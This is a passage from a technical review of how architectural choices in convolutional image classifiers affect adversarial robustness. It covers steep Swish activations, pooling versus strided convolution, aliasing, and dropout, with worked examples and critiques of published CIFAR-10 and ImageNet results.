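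So an ordinary Swish network could in principle match the tuned one exactly, even though its activation has a curvature of 0.5 instead of 7. In practice it doesn't, because training doesn't reach that solution. Several parts of the training procedure could be responsible.

- **Initialisation.** The scales normally start at 1, so most inputs to an activation lie within a few units of zero. Between −1 and 1, the slope of ordinary softplus goes only from 0.27 to 0.73, while with $\alpha$ = 28 it covers almost the full range from 0 to 1. To get the same effect with ordinary softplus, training would have to raise the scales from 1 to 28.
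- **Weight decay.** If it applies to the scales, it penalises a scale of 14 by 196 times as much as a scale of 1. In a network without normalisation, the pair of weights 14 and 1/14 costs 98 times as much as the pair 1 and 1.
- **Learning rate.** Under plain gradient descent, the scales in the ordinary Swish network would need a learning rate 196 times as high to follow the same path as those in the tuned network.

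GELU is very close to a Swish with $\alpha$ = 1.7, so the two are almost the same function at different scales. In the 2026 comparison, GELU still had 3.6 points more robust accuracy and 2.4 points more clean accuracy than Swish, which gives some idea of how much the scale matters.

This doesn't make the curvature results wrong, but it means the range of 4 to 10 applies to inputs of the size that the rest of the training procedure typically produces. With larger inputs, the best curvature would probably be lower. Yu and colleagues did not test this because they used each training method's original settings. A direct test would train ordinary Swish with scales that start at 14, exclude those scales from weight decay and adjust the learning rates. If ordinary Swish then matched the tuned Swish, designers could get the same benefit without changing the activation.

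The second part of the explanation, about sharpness, has a similar problem. Yu and colleagues measured the diagonal of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. For a weight $w$ between an input $x$ and a hidden unit, and with a squared loss, the entry is

$$\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial w^2}=\big(v\,\sigma'(z)\,x\big)^2+(f-y)\,v\,\sigma''(z)\,x^2$$

where $z$ is the unit's input, $v$ its outgoing weight, $f$ the network's output and $y$ the target. The activation's curvature does appear here, multiplied by the error $f-y$. The overall size of these entries was smallest at curvatures between 4 and 10, just where robust accuracy was highest.

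However, sharpness in this sense also depends on the scale of the weights. If we make a weight 14 times as large and compensate elsewhere, its entry becomes 196 times smaller, although the network still computes the same function. The sharpness measurements come from networks trained only on clean images, while the robust accuracies come from adversarially trained ones. The match between the two therefore doesn't establish that a flatter loss made the networks more robust.

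The rescaling argument does not apply to every replacement. For example, Min and Vidal's polynomial ReLU raises a unit's response to a power, which rescaling an ordinary ReLU cannot reproduce.

### A comparison that favours ReLU

Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) compared eleven activations in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* and concluded that ReLU usually performs best. They adversarially trained a modified ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD, added images with Gaussian noise to the training set, and tested with FGSM at 8/255. They trained each network twice, once with a fixed learning rate and once with a decreasing one. The table gives six of the eleven activations. HardTanh is a straight line capped at −1 and 1.

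| Activation | Clean, fixed rate | FGSM, fixed rate | Clean, falling rate | FGSM, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.08% | 67.96% | 80.90% | 50.67% |
| CELU | 82.61% | 42.02% | 77.85% | 57.64% |
| Softplus | 79.39% | 49.72% | 74.92% | 58.86% |
| Swish | 81.72% | 38.85% | 80.67% | 45.45% |
| GELU | 80.27% | 38.25% | 81.86% | 37.54% |
| HardTanh | 72.56% | 58.54% | 69.22% | 47.55% |

With a fixed learning rate, ReLU had the highest accuracy under FGSM of the eleven activations. When the learning rate fell during training, four activations beat it, including softplus by 8.2 points and CELU by 7.0. Dang and colleagues still preferred ReLU because none of the four also matched its accuracy on clean images. One of them, TELU, was 3.1 points more accurate than ReLU under FGSM and only 0.2 points less accurate on clean images. Changing the learning rate alone changed ReLU's accuracy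 by 17 points, so the ranking depends heavily on how the networks were trained.

The test is also much weaker than AutoAttack. It relies on FGSM and adds Gaussian noise to the attacked images to disrupt the perturbation. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times the attack's budget. A stronger attack would take several steps and average its gradients over many samples of noise.

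Some other figures suggest problems with the evaluation. A ReLU network with 78.65% clean accuracy scored 81% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 83% under DeepFool. That is impossible if all three figures are for the same test images, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Dang and colleagues also report 99.26% clean accuracy with ordinary training, while the ReLU network in *RCR-AF* reached 95.98% with strong data augmentation.

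The results also vary erratically with the number of PGD steps used in training. When Dang and colleagues increased the steps from 7 to 14 and then 21, accuracy under FGSM rose from 29.89% to 56.19% and then 60.05% for SELU, a scaled version of ELU. For a leaky ReLU with a random slope, it rose from 49.28% to 55.67%, then fell to 39.28%. With 21 steps, CELU beat ReLU in both clean accuracy (76.87% against 74.37%) and accuracy under FGSM (61.35% against 54.36%). They don't report how much the results vary across repeated runs.

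The disagreement with Yu and colleagues is smaller than the two conclusions suggest. In both comparisons, ReLU had higher robust accuracy than standard Swish and Mish. The clear winner in the 2026 comparison was a Swish 14 times as steep as usual, and Dang and colleagues did not include anything similar. They do mention earlier work in which Swish with an added parameter of 56.23 beat ReLU on both clean and robust accuracy. If that parameter is the steepness, the curvature was about 28, far above the supposed best range. The two comparisons do conflict over GELU, which was level with ReLU under AutoAttack in one but trailed it by 30 points under FGSM with a fixed learning rate in the other. Running AutoAttack on the GELU and ReLU networks from the FGSM test, without the added noise, would show how much of the 30-point gap is real.

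## What happens when pooling is removed or replaced

A pooling layer summarises each window of neighbouring values in one number and passes a smaller grid to the next layer. Researchers rarely delete pooling, because later layers are sized for the smaller grid. In the small network for left and right bars, the fully connected layer has weights for four values, and without pooling it would receive 16. Most experiments therefore keep the reduction in resolution and change only how the network computes the number for each window.

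The crudest replacement is subsampling, which keeps only the value at a fixed position in each window. If the small network keeps the top left value, the pooled values change from (1.8, 0.4, 1.8, 0) to (0, 0.4, 0, 0), the margin falls from 3.2 to −0.4, and the network outputs "right". If it keeps the top right value, the pooled values are (1.4, 0, 1.8, 0) and the margin is 3.2 again. With unchanged weights, the output therefore depends on where the edge of the bar falls in the window. Retraining lets the convolutions adapt, and clean accuracy then falls much less.

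### Convolutions in place of pooling

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, suggested three reasons why pooling might help. It might make the network less sensitive to small changes in the image, it lets later layers cover more of the image, or it might make training easier because it treats each channel separately. They suspected that only the reduction in resolution was essential. To describe pooling and convolution in the same terms, they wrote pooling as a norm over the window:

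$$s=\Big(\sum_{i\in W}|a_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The upper left window of the small network holds 0, 1.4, 0 and 1.8. Its $p$-norm is 3.2 for $p$ = 1 (four times the average) and 2.28 for $p$ = 2, and it approaches the maximum, 1.8, as $p$ grows without limit. A convolution also combines these values, but it uses learned weights and mixes the channels.

They tested two ways of removing max pooling on CIFAR-10. The first gave the preceding convolution a stride of 2, so that its kernel is applied only at every second position. The second replaced the pooling layer with a new convolution that has a stride of 2. Because the second option adds weights, they also trained a control network that had an extra convolution and kept its pooling. The table gives clean accuracy for three base networks of increasing depth, trained without data augmentation.

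| Version | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 87.53% | 89.80% | 90.26% |
| No pooling, preceding convolution strided | 86.54% | 89.02% | 89.81% |
| Strided convolution in place of pooling | 89.70% | 90.90% | 90.92% |
| Max pooling plus an extra convolution | 89.79% | 90.67% | 90.69% |

Removing pooling without adding anything lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Networks that replaced pooling with a convolution were up to 2.2 points more accurate, but comparison with the control network shows that nearly all of this gain came from the extra layer. With the number of weights held equal, the pooling and convolution versions differed by at most 0.23 points. Springenberg and his colleagues picked the best of four learning rates for each network and did not report the spread over repeated runs, so a difference that small is weak evidence that either version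 is better.

Springenberg and colleagues also trained a larger network without max pooling on ImageNet. It had about a sixth as many weights as AlexNet and a top-1 error of 41.2%, compared with AlexNet's 40.7%. The two networks differ in many other ways, so this shows only that a network can do reasonably well on ImageNet without max pooling. None of their networks was completely free of pooling, because each ended by averaging its class scores over the whole final grid, which is a form of average pooling. They did not test any of these networks against adversarial attacks.

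Other papers report different results for clean accuracy. *Towards Principled Design of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) reports that pooling beat strided convolution regardless of the architecture, dataset or number of weights, and that a ResNet became more accurate when pooling replaced its strided convolutions. The paper argues that, of pooling's effects, a strided convolution reproduces only the loss of resolution. How well a convolution replaces pooling probably depends on the convolution's size and on what the surrounding layers can learn. An experiment on robustness later in this section also suggests this.

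### Tolerance of small deformations

The traditional argument for pooling is that an object can shift or bend slightly without changing what it is, and that a summary over a window hides such changes from later layers. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, tested this directly. They laid a grid of control points over each image, moved the points at random by up to 10 pixels on ImageNet or 2 on CIFAR-10, and warped the image smoothly to match. For each layer, they then calculated

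$$\frac{d\big(r(x),\,r(\tau(x))\big)}{\text{median}\;d\big(r(x),\,r(y)\big)}$$

where $r$ is the layer's output, $\tau(x)$ is the warped image, $y$ is an unrelated image and $d$ is the cosine distance. A value of 1 means that warping an image changes the layer's output as much as swapping the image for a different one.

One study compared max pooling, average pooling, subsampling and two kinds of strided convolution on CIFAR-10, with five training runs for each. Before training, networks with pooling were clearly less sensitive to warping. After training, all five versions had nearly the same sensitivity at every layer. ImageNet networks with max pooling and with strided convolutions also ended up with similar sensitivity. The networks with max pooling had become more sensitive during training, so pooling had initially given them more tolerance than the task required.

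The trained networks got their tolerance to warping largely from smooth kernels, whose neighbouring weights are similar. A smooth kernel does some averaging, much like a small blur applied before a coarser kernel. Ruderman and colleagues measured roughness by adding up the differences between neighbouring weights and dividing by the total size of the weights. A 2×2 kernel of equal weights scores 0, the small network's edge detector scores 1, and a checkerboard of 1 and −1 scores 2. Kernels became smoother during training on both datasets, with or without pooling. When the researchers blurred random kernels before any training, the networks tolerated warping better, which is evidence that smoothness is a cause of the tolerance.

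When trained on random labels, the different versions no longer became alike, so the task rather than the architecture had caused the similarity. This helps to explain why Springenberg and his colleagues lost so little accuracy. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because the deformations were random, and Ruderman and his colleagues leave worst-case deformations for later work.

### How a perturbation passes through a window

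For non-overlapping $k\times k$ windows, we can work out exactly how much of a perturbation survives pooling. Let $r_1,\dots,r_{k^2}$ be the changes to the values in one window. Average pooling changes its output by their mean, and

$$\Big(\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_i r_i\Big)^2\le\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_i r_i^2$$

Adding this up over all windows shows that average pooling divides the ℓ2 length of a perturbation by at least $k$. With max pooling, the output of each window changes by at most the largest $|r_i|$, but an attacker can pass the whole perturbation on by raising only the largest value in each window.

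If a pooling window contains the values 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, an attacker can raise the maximum by 0.1 by adding 0.1 to the largest value, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.1. The smallest change that raises the average by 0.1 adds 0.1 to all four values and has an ℓ2 norm of 0.2. If all four values were equal, lowering the maximum by 0.1 would also take a change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.2, because every value would have to fall by 0.1.

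Average pooling loses its advantage over max pooling under an ℓ∞ budget. If every value in a window rises by $\varepsilon$, both the average and the maximum rise by $\varepsilon$. Average pooling helps only when the changes within a window partly cancel, and an attacker will try to give them all the same sign. The convolutions before the pooling layer may prevent this, since changing one pixel often raises some values in a window and lowers others.

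Random noise does cancel. Suppose four equal values each change by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, independently and with equal probability. The mean then has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon/2$ and no tendency to move up or down. The maximum falls only if all four values fall, which happens once in 16 cases, so on average it rises by

$$\tfrac{15}{16}\varepsilon-\tfrac{1}{16}\varepsilon=0.875\,\varepsilon$$

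Apart from this steady rise, the maximum varies about as much as the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.48ε. The rise also depends on the values being close together. If one value exceeds the others by more than $2\varepsilon$, the maximum moves up or down with that value, with equal probability.

A layer that shrinks perturbations may also shrink the useful differences between images. If two images differ by 1 in all four values of a window, average pooling reduces the ℓ2 length of the difference from 2 to 1. In the small network, near the point where the answer changes, the best ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by $12\varepsilon$ with max pooling and by $6\varepsilon$ with average pooling. But the margin starts at 3.2 with max pooling and at 1.45 with average pooling, so the answer changes at a budget of 0.267 with max pooling and 0.242 with average pooling. Average pooling leaves this network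 slightly easier to fool because it halves the effect of the attack but reduces the margin by more than half.

### Average pooling and the size of the gradient

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients grow with the square root of image size in networks with strided convolutions. They found that average pooling instead reduces the gradient, because its weights are much smaller than those of a randomly initialised convolution with as many inputs.

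During backpropagation, subsampling passes a window's gradient to a single position. Average pooling over a 2×2 window gives a quarter of the gradient to each of four positions, so its ℓ2 norm is half as large as with subsampling. At initialisation, three such layers reduce the gradient to an eighth. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, trained networks with average pooling were more robust than networks of similar accuracy with strided convolutions or max pooling, but the advantage was smaller than the theory predicts. One likely reason is that training can enlarge the weights of other layers, partly undoing the reduction.

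To test the effect of image size, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel into a block. Averaging over each block should help here because it would recover the original image exactly, making an ℓ∞ attack on the large image no more powerful than one on the original. With strong adversarial training, their networks behaved as if they had first shrunk the images to their original size.

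Real photographs contain fine detail that copying pixels does not add. On a 12-class set of 256×256 ImageNet photographs, adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at full size than on shrunken copies. Averaging at the input would have discarded information the network could use.

### Max pooling against trained convolutions

Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2022), in *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling*, asked whether convolutions with ReLUs can reproduce max pooling. One layer of ReLUs can compute the larger of two numbers. For the four values in a 2×2 window, a network can use one layer to find the maximum of each pair and a second to find the maximum of the two results. This method takes about $\log_2 d$ layers for $d$ values.

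Substitutes that take less computation do not reproduce the maximum exactly. For four values between 0 and 1, the best combination of a constant and their average can miss the maximum by up to 3/8. Combining a constant with the maxima of every group of three lowers the worst error to 1/8, and adding the maxima of all smaller groups lowers it to 1/16. The errors are largest when one value is much larger than the others. These limits apply to networks built from such partial maxima, and Matoba and colleagues do not claim that they hold for every ReLU network. A network also does not have to reproduce the maximum to classify well, as the CIFAR-10 results above show.

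One study tested the hypothesis that max pooling makes networks more robust because only the largest value in a window can affect the output. It replaced the max pooling layers of several networks with trained convolutions and attacked each version with FGSM, using three training runs per version. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 99.19% with max pooling and 98.54% with convolutions. Under attack at $\varepsilon$ = 2, accuracy was 84.90% with max pooling and 71.07% with convolutions, which widened the gap from less than one point to 14. The standard deviation across the three runs at this $\varepsilon$ was 1.5 points with max pooling and 4.1 with convolutions.

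That budget cannot be compared with others in the literature because the paper describes it as an ℓ∞ limit without giving the pixel scale. Accuracy kept falling as $\varepsilon$ rose from 1 to 5, which could not happen if valid pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

On CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet with four max pooling layers and tried three replacements.

| Version | Weights | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 |
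|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 4.7 million | 94.49% | 89.99% | 62.00% | 48.00% |
| Convolution over the same window | 10.2 million | 93.37% | 88.72% | 62.66% | 48.43% |
| Convolution with a 1×1 kernel | 5.3 million | 87.46% | 82.00% | 49.58% | 33.79% |
| Preceding convolution strided | 4.9 million | 89.22% | 83.89% | 54.93% | 38.89% |

The convolution over the same window was about as robust as max pooling but needed more than twice as many weights. The other two versions did worse under attack, though much of the gap already existed on clean images. The strided version was 5.3 points less accurate than max pooling on clean images and 7.1 points less accurate at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1. If FGSM corrected none of the original mistakes, it succeeded on 38% of the images that the strided network had classified correctly and 34% of those that the max-pooling network had.

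The two weaker versions also discard more of the image. A 1×1 kernel with a stride of 2 reads only one position in four. Both versions also replaced the last pooling layer, which had a 4×4 window, with a 1×1 kernel that reads only one position in 16. They are closer to the subsampling example at the start of this section than to pooling, which may explain why the version that reads the whole window did so much better.

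The results were closer for a smaller network on CIFAR-10, where the strided and max-pooling versions had the same number of weights. The strided version had lower clean accuracy (80.45% compared with 82.89%), about the same accuracy at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 (46.02% compared with 45.56%), and lower accuracy at $\varepsilon$ = 0.3 (19.51% compared with 22.64%).

The choice of attack could favour max pooling throughout the experiment. Max pooling passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window, so a single-step attack such as FGSM ignores values that would become the largest partway through the step. This was one reason FGSM failed on the small network at a budget of 0.28, even though a perturbation of 0.267 can change the network's answer. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can respond when a different value becomes the largest. The experiment did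 not include one, so it shows that max pooling resists FGSM better than some convolutions do, but not that it makes networks more robust.

### The size of the grid before the last pooling layer

Many networks, including ResNets, end with a pooling layer that reduces each channel's remaining grid of values to a single number. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, argue that this grid should be larger than usual if the layer averages, but not if it takes the maximum.

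Their argument treats the changes in the grid as random, independent of one another and zero on average. Let all the changes lie between $a$ and $b$, and let the grid have $H\times W$ positions. The probability that average pooling changes its output by $\gamma$ or more is then at most

$$2\exp\Big(-\frac{2HW\gamma^2}{(b-a)^2}\Big)$$

If the changes lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma=\varepsilon/2$, the bound is 27% for a 4×4 grid and 0.07% for an 8×8 grid. The bound is lower for a larger grid because there are more changes to cancel each other out. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the changes in a real network are unlikely to be independent, and an attacker would try to give them the same sign.

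For max pooling, they derived the bound

$$\frac{(b-a)\sqrt{\log\sqrt{2HW}}}{\gamma}$$

which gets worse as the grid grows. But for any grid of 2×2 or larger, this bound drops below 100% only when $\gamma$ is greater than $b-a$, and the changes can never be that large. It therefore gives no information about max pooling. A demonstration with randomly initialised networks did show the maximum moving further on larger grids, but the input was an entirely black image, so all the values in a grid started out equal. As the 2×2 calculation showed, that is the case in which noise pushes the maximum up most reliably.

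The experiments are more informative than the theory. Xu and his colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions. They varied the convolution strides to change the size of the final grid. The table shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Final grid | Average pooling, clean | Average pooling, PGD | Max pooling, clean | Max pooling, PGD |
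|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 78.53% | 49.05% | 79.36% | 47.30% |
| 4×4 (standard) | 82.56% | 53.50% | 81.49% | 53.29% |
| 8×8 | 84.13% | 55.37% | 81.12% | 52.87% |
| 16×16 | 82.65% | 54.96% | 78.59% | 50.17% |

In the standard network, using average or max pooling made almost no difference to robust accuracy. Average pooling was 2.5 points ahead with an 8×8 grid and 4.8 points ahead with a 16×16 grid. Even with average pooling, accuracy fell slightly from 8×8 to 16×16. Xu and his colleagues suggest that the units in such a network see too small a part of the image until very late.

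Reducing a stride enlarges every grid after it, not just the final one, so these gains may have little to do with the last pooling layer. Three of the networks with average pooling can be used to check this, because they all end with an 8×8 grid but differ in how many stages have larger grids. In the standard network, 55.67% of predictions stayed the same under attack at 8/255. The share was 55.72% when only the last stage had a larger grid, 56.51% when the last two did, and 57.11% when the last three did. If the gains depended on the number of values being averaged, all three networks should have gained about equally. Keeping a higher resolution through more of the network seems to matter more.

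The gain from the larger grid persists under AutoAttack. The next table compares the standard ResNet-18 with the 8×8 version for four methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, all with average pooling. AWP perturbs the weights as well as the images during training.

| Training | Clean, 4×4 | Clean, 8×8 | AutoAttack, 4×4 | AutoAttack, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.15% | 86.17% | 48.72% | 49.83% |
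| TRADES | 82.56% | 84.13% | 49.71% | 51.24% |
| TRADES with AWP | 82.69% | 84.36% | 51.84% | 53.51% |
| DAJAT | 84.45% | 85.96% | 52.76% | 54.14% |

Robust accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.7 points and clean accuracy by 1.5 to 2.0. Xu and his colleagues repeated each comparison five times and found these gains statistically significant, so this is some of the strongest evidence so far on any of the layers. On CIFAR-100, the larger grid raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points with PGD training but by only 0.2 with DAJAT. It also requires more computation. The researchers did not run AutoAttack on the networks with max pooling, so the robustness of the two kinds of pooling can be compared only under PGD.

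AlexNet and VGG-16 gained even more from smaller strides. Under PGD, robust accuracy rose from 36.57% to 41.97% for AlexNet and from 43.28% to 48.61% for VGG-16. Both networks kept max pooling between their convolutions and used average pooling only at the end, so these results are no reason to avoid max pooling earlier in a network.

On larger images, average pooling still outperformed max pooling, but enlarging the grid barely changed robust accuracy. Xu and his colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 128×128 pixels. Average pooling at the end of the network gave 87.47% clean and 47.13% robust accuracy, compared with 84.05% and 41.15% for max pooling. Enlarging the grid by keeping full resolution in the first stage lowered robust accuracy slightly, to 46.85%. Doing so in the second stage raised it to 47.80%.

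### Aliasing

Both strided convolution and pooling keep fewer values than they receive, and this can turn fine detail into a false coarse pattern. The effect is called aliasing. Suppose a row of values is 0.5 throughout and an attacker adds a change that alternates in sign:

$$0.6,\;0.4,\;0.6,\;0.4,\;0.6,\;0.4,\;0.6,\;0.4$$

If a row of brightness values alternates between 0.6 and 0.4, keeping every second value gives 0.6 throughout. The next layer then receives a uniform increase in brightness instead of a fine ripple around 0.5. If the row shifts by one position, the result is 0.4 throughout, a uniform decrease. Averaging neighbouring pairs gives 0.5 in both cases and removes the ripple completely. Max pooling over pairs gives 0.6 in both cases, so its output does not depend on the shift, but the false increase remains.

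The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before sampling. When values alternate between 0.6 and 0.4, blurring with the weights ¼, ½ and ¼ turns each 0.6 into 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5, and each 0.4 also becomes 0.5. Zhang (2019) added this blur to ordinary networks in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*. For max pooling, he first takes the maximum at every position, then blurs, then samples. He reports higher clean accuracy on ImageNet for several architectures and more stable predictions when images shift.

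The position of the blur affects whether it removes an attack's perturbation. Blurring after the maximum makes the output vary less with shifts, but it does not remove the perturbation in the row above, because the maximum over each neighbouring pair is already 0.6 everywhere and blurring a constant row changes nothing. Blurring after a convolution and before subsampling would remove it, as long as the activation in between had left the ripple intact.

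A blur also removes some detail that the smaller grid could have kept. The table shows how much of a wave survives when a layer reduces a row of eight values to four. Four values can represent a wave with one cycle correctly, but a wave with three cycles turns into a false wave with one cycle.

| Method | Constant | 1 cycle | 3 cycles | 4 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every second value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
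| Average pairs | 100% | 92% | 38% | 0% |
| Blur with ¼, ½, ¼, then sample | 100% | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Remove high frequencies, then sample | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Average pooling is thus a weak form of anti-aliasing, which may help explain its advantage over strided convolution in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments. The last row describes the layer from *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022). It takes the Fourier transform of the grid, discards the frequencies that the smaller grid cannot represent, and transforms the rest back.

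They proposed it mainly for single-step adversarial training and report that it prevents catastrophic overfitting and improves robustness. A plausible explanation is that aliasing lets the network use fine patterns to defeat the training attack without becoming robust to other perturbations. The benefit would then come largely from the effect on training, much as smoother gradients during training accounted for part of the gain from smooth activations.

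Removing aliasing cannot protect against every small perturbation. The first column of the table is 100% for all four methods, so the filter does not weaken a perturbation that raises every value by 0.1. An ℓ∞ budget allows slow changes across the image as well as fast ones, and a network that depends too heavily on coarse brightness would remain vulnerable to the slow ones.

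## What happens when dropout is removed or added

Dropout is normally off at test time, so removing it means retraining the network without it. Most experiments that do this measure clean accuracy, which dropout usually improves. The improvement is evidence that the network generalises better to unseen images, but it doesn't show that the worst small perturbation of an image has less effect. In linear regression, where dropout's effect has an exact formula, dropout can even make a model much easier to fool.

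### What dropout penalises

Linear regression predicts a number $y$ with a weighted sum of inputs, $\sum_j w_jx_j$. Suppose dropout acts on the inputs with drop probability $p$ and rescales the values it keeps. Each $x_j$ becomes $m_jx_j/(1-p)$, where $m_j$ is 0 or 1. Averaged over masks, this is still $x_j$, but it now has a variance of $x_j^2\,p/(1-p)$. The average squared error equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction, so

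$$\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\Big(y-\sum_j w_j\frac{m_jx_j}{1-p}\Big)^2\Big]=\Big(y-\sum_j w_jx_j\Big)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2$$

Over a whole training set, dropout therefore amounts to ordinary regression plus a penalty on each squared weight $w_j^2$ that is proportional to the sum of $x_j^2$ over the training examples. Srivastava and colleagues derive the same result in *Dropout*, with $p$ as the probability of keeping a value.

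Suppose one training example has two inputs, both equal to 1, and a target of 1. With $p$ = 0.5, the average loss is $(1-w_1-w_2)^2+w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is smallest when both weights are 1/3. At these weights, the four equally likely masks give predictions of 4/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0, with squared errors of 1/9, 1/9, 1/9 and 1. The average squared error is 1/3, which matches the formula's 1/9 + 2/9.

Only the mean and variance of the noise matter here, not whether it switches values on or off. Something similar seems to hold in convolutional networks. Srivastava and colleagues multiplied the hidden values by Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as dropout and got 87.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.4% for dropout. These are averages over ten runs, with a spread of 0.1 points.

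The exact formula does not extend to deep networks. There are approximations for logistic regression, but their assumptions become weaker with every added layer.

### Why this need not limit an ℓ∞ attack

A linear model's sensitivity to an ℓ∞ attack depends on the ℓ1 norm of its weights, $\sum_j|w_j|$, whereas dropout penalises the squares of the contributions $w_jx_j$.

To turn the regression example into a classifier, we add a mirror-image example with both inputs and the target equal to −1, and use the sign of the prediction as the class. The table compares training with and without dropout, first with two equal inputs and then with the second input a tenth as large as the first. Training without dropout starts from zero weights and uses gradient descent. The last column gives the perturbation budget an attacker needs to bring the prediction to zero.

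| Inputs | Training | Weights | Prediction | ℓ1 norm | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | No dropout | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | Dropout, p = 0.5 | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0.1) | No dropout | (0.99, 0.10) | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| (1, 0.1) | Dropout, p = 0.5 | (0.33, 3.33) | 0.67 | 3.67 | 0.18 |

When the two inputs are equal in size, dropout shrinks the prediction and the attacker's effect on it by the same factor, so the model is equally easy to fool with or without it. When one input is a tenth the size of the other, dropout makes the model five times easier to fool. Dropout may remove either input during training, so the best weights make both contribute equally, which requires a weight ten times as large on the small input. Ilyas and colleagues would call the small input a fragile feature, because it predicts the class perfectly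 but a change of slightly more than 0.1 reverses that prediction.

If all the inputs have the same average square, dropout's penalty becomes ordinary weight decay. Even then, the penalty doesn't determine the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which can differ widely between sets of weights with the same Euclidean length.

Adversarial training puts the ℓ1 norm directly into the loss. For logistic regression with labels $y=\pm1$, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that training on the worst perturbation within the budget amounts to minimising the average of

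$$\ln\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w^\top x+b)\big)\Big)$$

The difference from dropout is that the perturbation here depends on the weights, while dropout draws its masks without regard to them.

### Gains in clean accuracy

Hinton and colleagues tested dropout in two convolutional networks with max pooling. On CIFAR-10, dropout in the last hidden layer raised clean accuracy from 83.4% to 84.4%. On the 2010 version of ImageNet, 50% dropout in one fully connected layer raised it from 51.4% to 57.6%. They had used separate validation images to choose the architectures that did best with dropout, so the gains might have been smaller over networks designed to work without it.

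Srivastava and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison using a fully connected network. They trained the same ReLU network on MNIST with several kinds of regularisation and tuned the settings for each. Adding dropout to weight decay raised clean accuracy from 98.38% to 98.75%. Adding it to a cap on the length of each unit's weight vector raised accuracy from 98.65% to 98.95%.

The benefit of dropout also depends on the amount of training data. In experiments with MNIST training sets of 100 to 50,000 images, dropout gave no improvement with 100 or 500 images, because the network could memorise so few despite the noise dropout adds. The gain then grew with the size of the training set before declining again, since overfitting matters less with plenty of data.

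### Dropout between convolutions

Dropout should do less between convolutions than in fully connected layers, for two reasons. Convolutions reuse a small number of weights at every position, so they have less room to overfit. Neighbouring values in their output also carry similar information, so much of the signal survives when one is dropped. In the small network from the first section, the upper left pooling window contains 0, 1.4, 0 and 1.8 after the ReLU. If dropout removes the 1.8, max pooling passes on the 1.4 instead. Dropping the whole channel would remove both values.

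Early results still showed a clear benefit from dropout. The table gives clean accuracy for networks with three convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers, or for the best comparable network without dropout. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | No dropout | Dropout in fully connected layers | Dropout in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.05% | 96.98% | 97.45% |
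| CIFAR-10 | 85.02% | 85.68% | 87.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.52% | 58.74% | 62.80% |

On both CIFAR datasets, extending dropout from the fully connected layers to all layers improved accuracy more than adding it to the fully connected layers did. The CIFAR-10 figure in the first column comes from another group's network, so that column is not a strict control. The last column also includes dropout on the input pixels, so dropout in the convolutional layers may not account for all of the improvement.

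Srivastava and colleagues attribute the extra gain to the fully connected layers that follow the convolutions. They argue that dropout in the lower layers makes the input to these layers noisy, which keeps them from overfitting. If they are right, dropout between convolutions should help a ResNet less, because a ResNet averages its final grid and has only one fully connected layer, which computes the class scores.

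The standard ResNet has batch normalisation after each convolution and no dropout. Batch normalisation adds some noise of its own during training, because it rescales each image's values using the mean and spread of the current batch, and the other images in the batch change from step to step. Designers who want more regularisation can use stochastic depth, which randomly skips whole blocks during training. A block with a skip connection then computes

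$$x_{l+1}=x_l+m_l\,f_l(x_l)$$

where $m_l$ is 0 if the block is skipped and 1 otherwise. The skip connection still passes the block's input on, so the network keeps working when a block is missing. Skipping a block also removes all its values together, which avoids the problem of neighbours that carry the same information.

### When dropout should help

*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) derives equations for how a network with one hidden layer learns with dropout. A fixed "teacher" network with $M$ hidden units labels random inputs, and a "student" with $K$ hidden units learns from these labels, which include noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

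In the simplest case, the student has two hidden units and the teacher has one. Each student unit learns the teacher's weights plus some random error. Without dropout, both units train on the same examples and pick up similar errors, which add up in the output. With dropout, they often train on different examples, so their errors partly cancel. In simulation, the student trained with dropout was more accurate, even though its first unit matched the teacher less closely.

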